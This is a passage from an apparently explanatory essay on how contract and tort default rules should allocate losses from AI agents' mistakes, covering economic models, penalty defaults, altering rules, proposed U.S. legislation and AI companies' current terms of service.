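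If the law instead creates damages that nobody paid before, investment does change. It rises or falls with this product:

(1 − *a* − *a*ₚ − *w*) × (*b* + *b*ₚ)

Here *a* is a firm's costs that safety training cannot reduce, *w* is the cost of running the model, and *b* is the accident costs that training can reduce. The new liability adds *a*ₚ to *a* and *b*ₚ to *b*. The first bracket represents profitability, which matters because companies that sell less have less reason to invest, and the second represents the direct incentive to prevent accidents.

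Suppose the first bracket is initially 0.5 and *b* is 0.02, so their product is 0.010. A new liability that adds 0.01 of avoidable cost and 0.01 of unavoidable cost raises the product to 0.0147, and investment increases. A liability that adds 0.001 of avoidable cost and 0.10 of unavoidable cost lowers the product to 0.0084, and investment falls. Damages for losses that training could not prevent can therefore make a model less safe.

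Tsoy appears to disagree with De Chiara and colleagues about whether it matters who is liable, but they make different assumptions about what companies know. In Tsoy's model, firms know how much the provider has invested before they negotiate a fee, and in the extension they settle their own safety spending in the same negotiation. In De Chiara and colleagues' model, the operator has to guess how much has been invested. Tsoy's assumption is more realistic for two established companies that share test results, so a default that divides liability between them may affect little except the price. It would then also do little to correct a developer's underinvestment.

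#### Rules that apply only to deployers

Putting all the responsibility on deployers can also weaken a developer's safety efforts. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) study minimum safety standards in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*. In their model, the developer of a general-purpose system brings it to some level of safety, and a specialist firm can then make it safer. The two share the revenue, which grows with the final level of safety.

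In their simplest example, final safety is 0.5 without regulation, and a minimum standard of 0.49 for the specialist lowers it to 0.49. If the companies share revenue equally, each contributes 0.25 without the standard. With it, the developer can contribute nothing, because the specialist must reach 0.49 to sell the product and would rather do all the work than abandon it. The developer's profit rises from 0.1875 to 0.245, while the specialist's falls from 0.1875 to about 0.005.

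Laufer and colleagues prove that in this simple model, some weak standard backfires in this way whenever both companies receive a share of the revenue. Standards for both companies can work much better. If the developer must reach 0.5 and the specialist must reach 1, final safety doubles and each company's profit rises to 0.25 under an equal split. Each company was willing to do more if it could rely on the other, and the standards give it that assurance.

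This model covers regulation, but a negligence rule that applied only to deployers would be similar because a deployer would have to reach a certain level of care however little the developer had done. The fourth rule in the bookkeeping table reduces this danger because the developer pays for the losses that occur even when the deployer has been careful.

In Tsoy's model, minimum standards never reduce total safety investment, although very strict ones can drive the provider out of the market. Tsoy attributes Laufer and colleagues' different result to their simpler treatment of costs, competition and bargaining. It is therefore uncertain whether a weak standard for deployers would reduce safety in a real market.

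### Price increases and the customers who leave

Companies pass much of the cost of liability on to their customers. In a competitive market, a deployer that is liable for the bookkeeping agent's losses adds about $440 to its yearly fee. If the user is liable, the fee does not rise, but the user bears an expected loss of $1,000. Users therefore pay less when the deployer is liable.

A liable deployer that passes the cost on to its customers still has an incentive to be careful. If it set no spending limits, it would have to add $1,000 to its fee and lose customers to a rival that set limits and added $440. Customers can compare the two fees even if they know nothing about spending limits.

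Price increases cause more trouble when customers differ. *Manufacturer Liability for Harms Caused by Consumers to Others* (Hay and Spier, 2005) analyzes a competitive market for dangerous products such as guns, where both manufacturers and buyers can take precautions. If buyers can see how safe a product is and can pay for any harm they cause, the best rule makes them alone liable. They then use the product carefully, pay extra for worthwhile safety features and buy only if the product is worth its full cost to society. If buyers cannot pay for all the harm, making the manufacturer cover the shortfall can be better.

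But the manufacturer may not know which buyers are dangerous. In one example, a product costs $10 to make. Ninety-nine percent of buyers cause no harm and value it at $12.99, while the other 1% cause $300 of harm each and value it at $310.01. The harmful buyers have no money to pay damages. If the manufacturer is liable, its average cost is $13, a cent more than the safe buyers will pay, so they leave the market and the price for the remaining buyers rises to $310. Without manufacturer liability, everyone buys the product for $10 and society is better off, even though the victims receive nothing.

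The result depends on safe buyers being more sensitive to price than harmful ones. If harmful buyers are the first to stop buying when the price rises, manufacturer liability works better than holding only buyers liable.

Hay and Spier's argument for making buyers liable does not extend easily to subscribers to AI agents, who cannot see how safe an agent is. Hay and Spier's warning about prices applies less to the accounting-software company than to a gun manufacturer, which usually knows nothing about how a buyer uses its product. The software company handles its customers' invoices, so it could charge according to the value of payments or offer a cheaper plan that cannot send money. A firm with a few small bills would then not have to pay for the risks of a larger one.

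A laboratory that charges every deployer the same price for each unit of text is more like the gun manufacturer. Suppose 2% of its model's users reach it through payment agents, and each of them adds $200 to the laboratory's expected liability. Spread across all users, that cost is $4 per person, even for those who use the model only to translate letters. The laboratory could avoid this by selling access for payment agents under a separate license at a higher price.

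### Suppliers that withdraw

A supplier that cannot charge enough to cover its liability may stop supplying. American manufacturers of medical implants lost suppliers this way. In the 1980s a small company, Vitek, sold jaw implants that contained a few cents' worth of DuPont's Teflon. Many of the implants failed, Vitek went bankrupt in 1990, and patients sued DuPont. DuPont and other large companies then restricted or ended sales of their materials for permanent implants. In 1998 Congress passed a law that protects suppliers of these materials from most such suits.

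*When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2022) estimates the effect of this sharp increase in suppliers' liability risk using a difference-in-differences design, which compares the change in an affected group with the change in a similar unaffected group over the same period. Suppose innovation in implants fell by 20% while innovation in the comparison group grew by 10%. The estimated effect of the liability risk would be a fall of 30 percentage points. The comparison removes trends that affect both groups, such as a general fall in research spending, but it is only reliable if innovation in the two groups would otherwise have followed similar trends.

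Galasso and Luo found a large fall in innovation in medical implants but no significant effect on patents for polymers, the class of materials that includes Teflon. The decline therefore appeared among the implant makers, who were the suppliers' customers, rather than among the suppliers who faced the lawsuits. If a rule-maker made AI laboratories liable and then looked only at their research, it could miss a similar effect on the companies that build agents with the laboratories' models.

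Later work suggests that lawsuits can have narrower effects. Galasso and Luo's *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (2026) combines lawsuit records with data on new products from leading medical device firms. After litigation, both the defendants and other firms in the same device category became less likely to introduce new products. The decline did not spread to other categories, and the firms did not slow their patenting.

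Both studies measure innovation, so they cannot show whether the lost products would have been good for patients. Some could have been dangerous. A large AI laboratory is also less likely to withdraw than DuPont was. Implants were a tiny part of DuPont's business, and DuPont could do little to make another company's jaw implant safer. Agents are a central product for the large AI laboratories, which can prevent some of the losses by testing their models.

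Under the fourth rule in the bookkeeping table, testing and damages cost the developer $260 per customer. If the developer adds that amount to its fee, the deployer pays $300 in total, including $40 for its own limits. This is less than the $440 the deployer would pay if it alone were liable and the developer did no testing. Both companies therefore have a reason to keep doing business with each other, if the developer can estimate the damages and charge for them. If the developer thought one faulty update could misdirect thousands of payments at once, it might prohibit payment agents in its terms of use.

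A developer that gives its model away can't cover liability costs by raising a fee. If it were liable for every payment agent built with its model, it might stop releasing models or release less capable ones. The EU's exemption for free software supplied outside a commercial activity avoids this problem, but it also removes the liability that would lead the developer to spend the $60 on testing.

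## Choosing between the term most parties want and a penalty default

A default rule can change what the parties tell each other before they sign, as well as what companies spend on safety. A deployer that doesn't know which customers could lose $100,000 cannot give them extra protection, and a customer that doesn't know how often an agent fails may choose an unreliable one. The term that most parties want may let them keep such information to themselves, whereas a penalty default is meant to make them disclose it.

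### What most parties would have wanted

A majoritarian default fills a gap with the term most parties would have agreed to if they had discussed it. Lawyers often call this the "would have wanted" standard. Craswell (1998), in *Contract Law*, gives two economic arguments for it. First, it saves drafting costs. Second, parties will keep whatever term the law supplies for events too unlikely to be worth a clause, so that term should be the most efficient one.

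Informed parties would usually choose the term with the lowest total cost, because they can share the saving through the price. In the bookkeeping example, misdirected payments cost an average of $1,000 a year if the user is liable. If the developer is liable unless the deployer was careless, precautions and losses together cost $300. An informed joinery firm would accept a $300 increase in its fee to avoid a $1,000 expected loss, and its suppliers would break even. On these figures, the majoritarian default puts the loss on the suppliers.

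Real users may not know the figures. If they wrongly believe that agents almost never err, they might agree to bear every loss for a $10 discount. Craswell suggests that whether the default should follow that mistaken preference depends on how hard the default is to change. If changing it is easy, the parties will write the mistaken term anyway, so the law may as well supply it. If changing it is hard, most of them will keep the default, so a better term will help them. The default may also shape what people want, since subscribers who are used to refunds for an agent's mistakes may come to value them more.

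The word "majoritarian" is slightly misleading, because the best default is not always the most popular one. For example, if 700 customers each value term A at $5 more than term B, and another 300 each value B at $50 more than A, then B is the better default because it creates more total value, even though fewer customers prefer it.

| Cost of changing the default | If the default is A | If the default is B |
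|---|---|---|
| $10 | 300 customers change it, at a total cost of $3,000 | 700 customers keep a term they dislike and lose $3,500 |
| $60 | 300 customers keep a term they dislike and lose $15,000 | 700 customers keep a term they dislike and lose $3,500 |

When changing the default costs $60, the term the minority wants is a much better default. A legislature could instead write different defaults for small and large firms, but finer distinctions make the law more complex and its application harder to predict.

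### Ayres and Gertner's objection

Ayres and Gertner argued that the "would have wanted" standard can reward a party for leaving a gap in a contract on purpose, though they did not reject the standard altogether. A penalty default pushes that party to disclose what it knows.

Sometimes a penalty default is meant to get information to the court. If a contract for the sale of goods does not state a price, the Uniform Commercial Code supplies a reasonable one. If it does not state a quantity, many courts refuse to enforce the contract, which in effect sets the quantity at zero. Because nobody signs a contract to buy nothing, the rule makes the parties state a quantity, which is much easier for them to supply than for a judge to guess.

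A penalty default can also lead the better-informed party to tell the other about the law. Ayres and Gertner discuss a real estate broker who knows the legal rule on who keeps the deposit if a buyer withdraws, and a seller who doesn't. If the default favors the seller, the broker has to raise the subject to get a share. An agent's deployer is in a similar position to the broker. Its lawyers know who bears the loss from a mistaken payment, whereas a subscriber may assume that the company will pay. If the default makes the deployer liable, the subscriber is right unless the deployer writes a different term, and a prominent term would tell the subscriber about the change.

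### Hadley v. Baxendale

Ayres and Gertner's central example is *Hadley v. Baxendale*, an English case from 1854. A mill's crankshaft broke, and the miller hired a carrier to take it to an engineer to be copied. The carrier delivered it several days late, which kept the mill idle longer, and the miller sued for the lost profits.

The court rejected the claim. It held that a party who breaks a contract must pay for losses that arise in the usual course of things, or that both parties had in mind when they made the contract. The court thought a late crankshaft would not usually stop a mill, since a miller might have a spare.

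A miller without a spare crankshaft would have wanted full compensation, and would have paid the carrier for extra care. The *Hadley* rule denies him that compensation unless he tells the carrier he has no spare. Once he does, the carrier can put the crankshaft on the first available coach and charge for it. If every customer automatically received full compensation, the miller would have no reason to say anything, and the carrier would treat his crankshaft like any other parcel.

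Not everyone agrees that the law contains penalty defaults. In a 2006 symposium on default rules in the *Florida State University Law Review* (Volume 33, Issue 3), law professor Eric Posner called the penalty default "a theoretical curiosity that has no existence in contract doctrine." Modern American law gives him some support, because courts now award damages for any loss that the party in breach had reason to foresee. A carrier that had reason to foresee that the mill would stop may have to pay even if the miller never mentioned the risk.

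Boardman (2013), in *Penalty Default Rules in Insurance Law*, answers Posner by pointing to a rule that courts use constantly, which is to interpret an ambiguous contract against the party that drafted it. For instance, a business policy that covers "tangible property" may leave it unclear whether the insurer must pay for lost data. Many courts apply the rule to punish insurers deliberately, hoping for clearer policies. But Boardman thinks it works badly, because policyholders are hard to inform and insurers can tolerate a penalty that falls equally on their competitors and that customers ultimately pay for.

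Posner's claim is about existing doctrine, so it is a weak objection to legislating a new rule for AI agents. Boardman's objection is more serious because most users of agents also sign a standard form.

### When customers hide what they could lose

In an invented example, an agent fails for 1% of its customers each year. A failure would cost 95% of customers $1,000 each and the other 5% $100,000 each, perhaps because a missed payment would halt a building project. An extra check costs the deployer $200 per customer and cuts the failure rate to 0.2%. Deployers compete on price and cannot tell the two groups apart.

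| Cost per customer per year | Ordinary customer | High-stakes customer | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected loss without the check | $10 | $1,000 | $59.50 |
| The check plus the remaining loss | $202 | $400 | $211.90 |

Only the high-stakes customers should have the check. If the default makes the deployer fully liable, the deployer adds the average expected damages, $59.50, to everyone's fee. A high-stakes customer that declared its stake would have to pay $400, so it stays silent. The deployer does not run the check for anyone, because it would spend $200 per customer to save an average of $47.60 in damages.

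Now suppose the default caps recovery at $1,000 unless the customer has declared a higher stake. A high-stakes customer that says nothing pays $10 for the capped cover and bears an expected $990 itself. If it declares its stake, it pays $400 for the check and full cover. It therefore declares, and the total cost of serving it falls from $1,000 to $400. For 1,000 customers, the total falls from $59,500 to $29,500.

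High-stakes customers might still prefer full liability, because they paid only $59.50 under it and ordinary customers paid for most of their cover. The cap ends that subsidy and saves each ordinary customer $49.50.

In the 2006 symposium, the economist Eric Maskin asked whether penalty defaults have any theoretical rationale. Ayres's *Ya-Huh: There Are and Should Be Penalty Defaults* (2006) takes him to claim that they are inefficient. One reason to doubt their rationale is that a deployer can sort its customers under either default by offering two plans, one with a $1,000 cap for $10 and one with full cover for $400. Ordinary customers would choose the first and high-stakes customers the second.

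The default still determines who has to change it. If changing it costs each customer $20, 50 of 1,000 customers pay a total of $1,000 under the cap, while the other 950, the ordinary customers, pay a total of $19,000 under full liability. If changing it costs more than $49.50, ordinary customers will not opt out of full liability, so the two groups stay mixed together. The cap separates them as long as declaring a stake costs less than $600. A penalty default is therefore most useful where deployers offer everyone the same form.

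#### How high the cap should be

The cap can be higher than $1,000. In this example, any cap below about $64,000 leaves a high-stakes customer worse off if it stays silent than if it declares its stake. Oren Bar-Gill's *Quantifying Foreseeability* (2006) calculates the best cap for a market with many kinds of buyer and reaches a similar result. When declaring a stake is easy, the best cap is well above the average buyer's loss, because a higher cap spares buyers with middling stakes the trouble of declaring them.

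Bar-Gill also finds that better technology lowers the best cap. If the agent's failure rate halved to 0.5% and the check still removed 80% of the risk, the highest cap that worked would fall to about $43,000. A legislature that set a cap in 2027 might have to revise it as agents improve.

Schwartz and Scott (2016), in *The Common Law of Contract and the Default Rule Project*, doubt that lawmakers can write good defaults of this kind. They argue that the right term usually depends on the trade or the parties, and that drafters of general contract law lack this local knowledge. Drafters fall back on vague standards, which companies then contract out of. The defaults that have lasted are simple rules a court can apply in any trade, such as setting damages at the difference between the contract price and the market price.

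The objection applies to a fixed cap for every agent. A $1,000 cap would be generous for an agent that books restaurants and tiny for one that pays suppliers. A default that used a figure from the parties' own records would be less vulnerable to this objection. The deployer could owe whatever amount the agent sent to the wrong account, while the user would have to declare any further loss in advance. The joinery firm could recover its $20,000 by showing a bank statement. If the timber merchant stopped deliveries and the firm lost an $8,000 profit on a staircase, it could recover that profit only if it had warned the deployer beforehand.

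Ayres answered Eric Posner more generally in *Valuing Modern Contract Scholarship* (2003), arguing that lawmakers do not need a complete model of every market because they can often judge which problem is most serious in a particular setting. Ayres described the disagreement as largely empirical. For AI agents, the empirical question is whether customers have large hidden stakes, and a deployer's records of past claims could help answer it.

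### Why customers might stay silent anyway

Adler (1999), in *The Questionable Ascent of Hadley v. Baxendale*, argues that customers may hide their stakes even when suppliers compete and it costs nothing to declare them. In the standard account, a high-stakes customer is one that loses more from a failure. Adler points out that such a customer may also be more likely to suffer a loss of any size. If it declares a high stake, it reveals this too, and the supplier will charge it more for ordinary losses as well as exceptional ones.

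Suppose an agent is out of service for one day a year. The outage costs 95% of customers an expected $10 each, all of it below the cap. The other 5% are busy firms with bills due almost every day. Each expects to lose $300 below the cap and another $100 above it. A $200 backup system would prevent 80% of a busy firm's losses, reducing its total cost, including the backup, from $400 to $280.

A busy firm that declares its situation therefore pays $280. One that stays silent pays $24.50, the average cost of the capped cover, and bears the other $100 itself, for a total of $124.50. The firm therefore stays silent, and the deployer does not install the backup. If busy firms stay silent despite the cap, the cap only makes their cover worse. A higher cap, or none, might be better because the deployer would at least take account of the whole loss.

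A default that paid every customer a fixed $10 per outage would make busy firms come forward, because those that stayed silent would bear almost $400 of losses themselves. Adler considers rules like this but objects that customers who lost nothing would also be paid, and that a larger fixed sum might tempt them to invent failures.

Adler's problem is smaller when the supplier can see what makes a customer expensive to serve. Unlike a carrier, which cannot see inside a parcel, the deployer of a bookkeeping agent can count its customers' payments and charge more to firms that make more of them. It is harder for the deployer to see how much a late payment would harm a customer's building project. In *Hadley Reprise*, a reply to critics, Adler agreed that penalty defaults can make expensive customers identify themselves, perhaps in a broad range of circumstances, and said only that the range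 was narrower than scholars had thought.

#### Suppliers with market power

Suppliers with market power create a different problem, which Johnston describes in *Strategic Bargaining and the Economic Theory of Contract Default Rules* (1990). A customer that says a failure would be ruinous also reveals that it values the service highly, and the supplier may raise the price. In the two-group example, a high-stakes customer saves $600 by declaring its stakes, so it will keep quiet if it expects the deployer to raise other charges by more than that.

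Johnston adds that suppliers have little incentive to bring up extra cover. A customer is more likely to pay for it if it thinks failures are common, but a deployer trying to sell an agent wants the customer to think failures are rare. Johnston therefore favors broader default liability, under which a supplier pays for foreseeable losses even without a declaration.

Johnston also looked at hundreds of cases about such losses, spanning about 120 years. Hardly any claimants said that they had warned the other party of unusually large losses. This is weak evidence, as Johnston acknowledges, and it may partly reflect which disputes reach court, since a customer that declares its stake and buys cover has less to sue over. Still, if penalty defaults worked as well as they do in the simple model, the records would probably contain a few more of these warnings.

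Competition between deployers limits the price increase, especially if a customer can move its records to a rival. A deployer could also publish its charges for extra cover, so that a customer with $100,000 at stake could see the price before revealing its stake. That would make it harder to charge each customer the most it would pay.

### When the supplier hides the failure rate

A penalty default aimed only at customers can lead them to disclose how much they would lose from a failure, but not how often the agent fails, which the deployer or developer knows better.

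Suppose two deployers sell bookkeeping agents to firms that each have $20,000 at stake. One spends $100 per customer on testing and spending limits, and its agent misdirects a payment for 1% of customers a year. The other spends nothing on these precautions, and its rate is 5%.

| Per customer per year | Careful deployer | Careless deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Precautions | $100 | $0 |
| Expected loss | $200 | $1,000 |
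| Added to the fee if the user bears the loss | $100 | $0 |
| Added to the fee if the deployer bears the loss | $300 | $1,000 |

The careless deployer looks $100 cheaper if users bear the loss and cannot see the failure rates, but $700 more expensive if deployers bear the loss.

A penalty default could make a supplier fully liable for its agent's failures unless it published measured failure rates. A careless supplier would lose customers whether it accepted full liability or published its rates. A careful supplier could publish its 1% failure rate and offer a cheaper plan to users who preferred to bear more of the risk, such as a firm whose accountant already reviews every payment.

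The rate would have to be for the job the agent actually does. The joinery firm would learn a lot from a rate such as "one misdirected payment per 10,000 sent", but very little from a high score on a general test of language models. The supplier would also have to update the figure when it changed the model, and would lose its protection if it understated the rate.

Small deployers would struggle to produce a reliable error rate. If two of a start-up's 40 customers had a misdirected payment last year, the true annual rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.6% to 17%. A deployer with 50,000 customers could measure the same 5% rate to within about 0.2 percentage points. The start-up could stay fully liable until it had more data, or several small deployers using the same model could pool their results.

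#### Suppliers that simply opt out

Ben-Shahar (2009), in *A Bargaining Power Theory of Default Rules*, argues that a default designed to improve the weaker party's bargain is futile because the stronger party will contract out of it. Ben-Shahar also criticizes the idea that a court can always find a term both parties would have wanted, because some terms only divide money between them. For example, a seller wants payment a month earlier for the same reason that the buyer wants to pay a month later, and neither date makes the transaction more valuable overall. When a contract omits such a term, Ben-Shahar would have courts supply the one that the stronger party would probably have obtained.

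For some of the loss from an agent's mistakes, the choice of who bears it may affect little besides the price. Suppose a bookkeeping agent still causes an expected loss of $200 a year after all worthwhile testing and spending limits. If nobody could reduce that loss further, moving it from the user to the deployer would mostly raise the deployer's fee by $200. But the allocation often affects more than the price, because the party that bears the loss has a reason to keep testing the model or to write clearer instructions.

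A disclosure default also has a different purpose from the rules that Ben-Shahar calls futile. It is meant to make the deployer publish its failure rates, so it succeeds even if a strong deployer escapes liability by publishing them. Disclosure has to be a condition of contracting out, because the default would fail if the deployer could escape with a sentence buried in its standard form.

The two approaches also differ when a court strikes down an excessive term, such as one that excludes all liability for the agent's actions. Ben-Shahar would replace it with the most supplier-friendly term the law allows, because that is closest to the original bargain. Under a penalty default, the supplier would be fully liable. That departs further from what the parties signed, but it gives suppliers a reason not to write excessive terms and hope nobody challenges them.

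### Combining the two conditions

The law can get both sides to disclose information. It can offer the liability cap only to a deployer that has published its failure rate, and let a customer raise the cap by declaring how much it stands to lose.

| | The customer declares nothing | The customer declares a $100,000 stake |
|---|---|---|
| The deployer publishes no failure rate | The deployer pays the actual loss | The deployer pays the actual loss |
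| The deployer publishes a measured rate | The deployer pays up to $1,000 | The deployer pays up to $100,000, and can charge for the cover |

In the two-group example, a deployer that published nothing would have to add $59.50 to every customer's fee. A rival that published its rate could offer ordinary customers capped cover for $10. They would move to the rival, leaving the first deployer with the high-stakes customers, whom it could not serve for less than $400 each. Competition would therefore push deployers to publish, and high-stakes customers would pay for the check at either company.

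This also answers part of Johnston's objection, because the deployer now has a reason to reveal how often its agent fails. A customer that knows the rate is 1% can work out that leaving $99,000 of its stake uncovered has an expected cost of $990 a year. That figure gives the customer a better reason to declare its stake than a general warning that "AI can make mistakes".

A deployer that publishes the rate gets a cap on its liability instead of complete immunity. In De Chiara and colleagues' model, a developer that owes no damages has no reason to improve an agent whose accuracy customers cannot see. Publishing the rate solves that problem only if customers read it and compare it with other agents' rates. Many won't, so the deployer should still owe some damages for ordinary failures.

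### The RISE Act

Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, introduced the *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025*, or RISE Act, in the U.S. Senate on June 12, 2025. The bill would offer developers a different exchange, giving them immunity from civil liability when "learned professionals", such as doctors and lawyers, use their AI products to serve clients.

According to LegisTrack's *RISE Act of 2025*, a developer would first have to publish and keep up to date a model card, which is a technical summary of the system, and a model specification, which sets out how the developer intends the model to behave. The developer could remove trade secrets from the specification only if they were unrelated to safety, and would have to justify each removal in writing.

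Particle.news' *Lummis Introduces RISE Act to Shield AI Developers From Lawsuits* reports that the model card would cover training data sources, intended uses, performance and known limitations. Developers would have 30 days to update their documents after releasing a new version or discovering a significant type of failure. Immunity would not cover recklessness, willful misconduct, fraud or misrepresentation.

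Senator Lummis said in her press release, *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (2025), that the bill "doesn't create blanket immunity for AI" and that professionals would remain responsible for their advice. AIP's *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act of 2025* lists no co-sponsors for the bill and no action since its introduction. Like the AI LEAD Act, the bill will lapse on January 3, 2027, unless Congress passes it first.

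The bill resembles a penalty default because a developer that discloses nothing remains exposed to ordinary liability. But the developer would escape that liability by satisfying a statute, without needing the other party's agreement. Bradley Karkkainen, in *Information-Forcing Environmental Regulation* (2006), calls similar rules in environmental law "regulatory penalty defaults", which apply only if the regulated company has not made a satisfactory alternative arrangement.

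Restricting the bill to professionals partly answers Boardman's concern about people who are hard to inform. A radiologist has the training to understand a table of error rates and a legal duty to check the results. The patient probably has neither, and may not know that the hospital uses AI. A general immunity from civil liability would presumably bar both the radiologist and the patient from suing the developer, even though only the radiologist had a chance to read the model card.

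The exchange also protects developers more than a capped default would. A developer with complete immunity would test its model only if customers noticed the better results and paid for them. General performance figures might not be enough for customers to notice, because an accountant, for example, needs to know how often the model accepts a forged invoice.

The RISE Act fits delegated agents poorly. It assumes that a professional will review the AI's output before relying on it, but a delegated agent has often sent the money before anyone checks. The joinery firm's owner is probably not a learned professional, so the Act's immunity would not apply unless an accountant ran the agent for the firm.

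A newer House proposal would move the law in the opposite direction. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, reports that the CLAIM Act, from Massachusetts Representative Lori Trahan, would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. Disclosure is a much weaker substitute for liability when the third party is a stranger, because a stranger cannot negotiate for better terms after reading a model card.

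### A test for choosing the default

A penalty default is worth considering only if one party has information that would change what the other does. Craswell notes that some mass-market sellers cannot adjust their products or prices for individual buyers, so they gain nothing from learning what a buyer has at stake. A deployer can often switch on an extra check for one account, but a laboratory that sells the same model to everyone may not be able to.

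| What the parties know and can do | Suitable default |
|---|---|
| Neither has useful information that the other lacks | The majoritarian term |
| The customer knows that it has an unusual stake, and the deployer could protect it | A cap unless the customer declares the stake |
| The supplier knows the failure rate, and customers could compare rates | Full liability unless the supplier publishes measured rates |
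| Each has information that the other could use | The two conditions together |
| Consumers are unlikely to read or use the information | The majoritarian term |
| Two companies with lawyers can easily write their own term | A simple rule that courts can apply cheaply, even if few companies would choose it |

Before adopting a cap, a rule-maker also has to estimate how many high-stakes customers would fail to declare. If declaring takes $20 of a customer's time, each one that declares reduces the total cost by $580 compared with full liability. But each one that stays silent is exposed to a 1% chance of an almost uncovered $100,000 loss. If that loss would bankrupt the firm and cause another $50,000 of harm to its workers and creditors, silence adds an expected $500. With *s* as the share of high-stakes customers that stay silent, the cap is better than full liability only if:

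(1 − *s*) × $580 > *s* × $500

The cap therefore does more good than harm if fewer than about 54% of high-stakes customers stay silent. Nobody has measured that share for AI agents, but Johnston's cases suggest it could be high. This is a reason to keep small firms under full liability unless they are asked directly at sign-up how much a failure could cost.

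## Setting the conditions for contracting out

Under the combined default, a deployer must publish its failure rate before it can cap its liability. This requirement is an altering rule, which sets out what parties must do to replace a default with a different term. Ayres (2012) introduced the idea in *Regulating Opt-Out* as the neglected third question about any contract rule, after whether the rule is mandatory and what the default should be.

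A good default can fail if its altering rule, which sets how parties contract out, is too easy to satisfy. Under the Uniform Commercial Code, a merchant's sale includes an implied promise that the goods are of ordinary quality, called merchantability. A seller can exclude that promise with a conspicuous clause that mentions "merchantability", or by selling the goods "as is". The buyer cannot learn from either phrase how often the goods fail. If a deployer could also remove its liability with the words "as is", careful and careless deployers would both do so, and customers could not tell them apart.

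### Ayres's theory of altering rules

The simplest aim for an altering rule is to make opting out easy for parties who want a different term. Courts often fail to do even this. In a 1966 case about a computer that its manufacturer could not deliver, Judge Henry Friendly made the manufacturer bear the risk that its technology would not work. He added that the language for avoiding this risk was "well known and often used", but did not supply it. Ayres could find no scholar who had identified the words, and suggests that courts state sufficient wording in a footnote.

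Cheap methods can cause two kinds of error. Judicial error occurs when a court misreads what the parties agreed. Party error occurs when one of them does not know what it agreed to, and this is the main danger with agents. A subscriber who wrongly believes that the deployer covers misdirected payments will not bother to check the bank statement. Ayres describes several altering rules that reduce error at the price of some extra effort:

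- Clarity-requiring rules demand wording that leaves no doubt about the change.
- Thought-requiring rules make a party stop and consider it, much as Windows asks users to confirm that they want to delete a file.
- Train-and-test rules teach a party what the new term does and check that the lesson worked.
- Password rules attach a fixed legal effect to particular words.

Other altering rules deliberately make opting out harder. Ayres calls these "impeding" rules and recommends considering them where a term could harm outsiders or the parties themselves, but not badly enough to justify a ban. They create a sticky default, which only people with a strong reason will change. The law can also impose an altering penalty on parties that try to opt out by a method it disfavors. For example, a deployer that hid a liability exclusion in its standard terms could lose the right to any cap on its liability.

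### Klass's response

Klass (2012), in *Interpretation and Construction in Altering Rules*, accepts the project but argues that Ayres covers only half of it. Ayres mostly discusses what Klass calls "juristic" altering rules, which specify an act that will produce a given legal result. Under "hermeneutic" rules, the result depends on what the parties' words and conduct meant in ordinary life, whether or not anyone was thinking about the law.

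Suppose the joinery firm emails the accounting-software company, "Our accountant looks at every payment, so don't worry about mistakes." Under a hermeneutic rule, a court would ask whether a reasonable reader would take this as giving up the right to compensation. If a juristic rule required a signed form, the firm would keep that right despite the email. A hermeneutic rule could also help the firm if the company had advertised an agent that "pays your bills safely", because a court could weigh that promise against a contrary clause in the standard terms.

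Klass adds a third reason for making some defaults hard to change, besides protecting outsiders and the parties. Contract law also enforces moral duties, such as the duty to keep a promise. When opting out is hard but possible, determined parties can avoid those duties without this becoming routine.

Express opt-outs can also damage trust. Two firms that have relied on informal agreements for years may resent a form that begins by allocating liability. That resentment could matter to Visa and BILL, which designed their pilot together, but would matter little to a $20 subscriber who has never spoken to anyone at OpenAI.

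Klass and Ayres disagree about whether the law should recognize many ways of opting out. Ayres thinks recognizing many ways makes the law easier to learn. Klass replies that this mostly helps the party writing the contract, while the party reading it has to recognize every phrase that might remove a right. For agents sold on standard terms, Klass has the better argument. One prescribed statement, the same for every deployer, would be easier for customers to recognize and for journalists and comparison sites to explain.

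### What AI companies' terms do now

Consumer terms already assign most losses to the user. The table compares OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), effective January 1, 2026, with Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), effective October 8, 2025. OpenAI's version predates Dots, which may have additional terms.

| Term | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Warranty | None; the service is "as is" | None; the service and the agent's actions are "as is" |
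| Losses excluded entirely | Indirect losses, including lost profits and lost data | All damages, direct or indirect |
| Cap on anything still owed | Fees for the past 12 months or $100, whichever is greater | Fees for the past 6 months or $100, whichever is greater |
| Who indemnifies the company against outsiders' claims | Business users | Every user |
| Who answers for the agent | The user relies on output at their "sole risk" | The user is responsible for "all Actions" |

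Both sets of terms apply only as far as the law allows. For a $20-a-month subscriber who has paid for a year, OpenAI's liability cap is $240 and Anthropic's is $120. If an agent caused a $50,000 loss, the subscriber would bear at least $49,760 under OpenAI's terms and $49,880 under Anthropic's.

These terms cover agents as well as chatbots. Anthropic applies its consumer terms to people who use Claude Code and Claude Cowork, its agents for programming and office work, on individual plans. Under those terms, users should not rely on the agent's actions without independently confirming their accuracy. That is reasonable advice for a draft letter, but a user who delegates payments to avoid reviewing them can confirm a payment's accuracy only after the money has been sent.

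OpenAI's indemnity binds only businesses and organizations, but Anthropic's binds individual subscribers too. If a subscriber's agent falsely accused a man of fraud and he sued Anthropic, the subscriber would have to cover the cost under its terms, as far as the law allowed.

Other companies' terms are similar. Fortnow and Kim, in *Contract and Commercial Law Challenges with AI Products and Services*, report that in August 2023 Google's general terms offered its services "as is" and capped liability at the greater of $200 or the fees paid. xAI's consumer terms of April 2026 set the cap at $100 or the fees paid, according to Loyal Agents, a project that compares AI providers' terms. OpenAI's *Service Terms* also make anyone who builds a customized version of ChatGPT "solely responsible" for its content and configuration, as between the builder and OpenAI.

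Companies use such similar terms that customers cannot infer from them whose agent is more reliable. The law does set some limits on these terms. Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* notes that courts might find a term unconscionable if it puts all responsibility on users. It also describes a rule in the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law that 49 states have adopted, that sometimes lets individuals cancel a mistaken transaction if the system gave them no chance to prevent or correct the error. No contract can remove that right, but the rule only undoes the purchase and does not make the deployer pay for other losses.

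#### Microsoft's copyright indemnity

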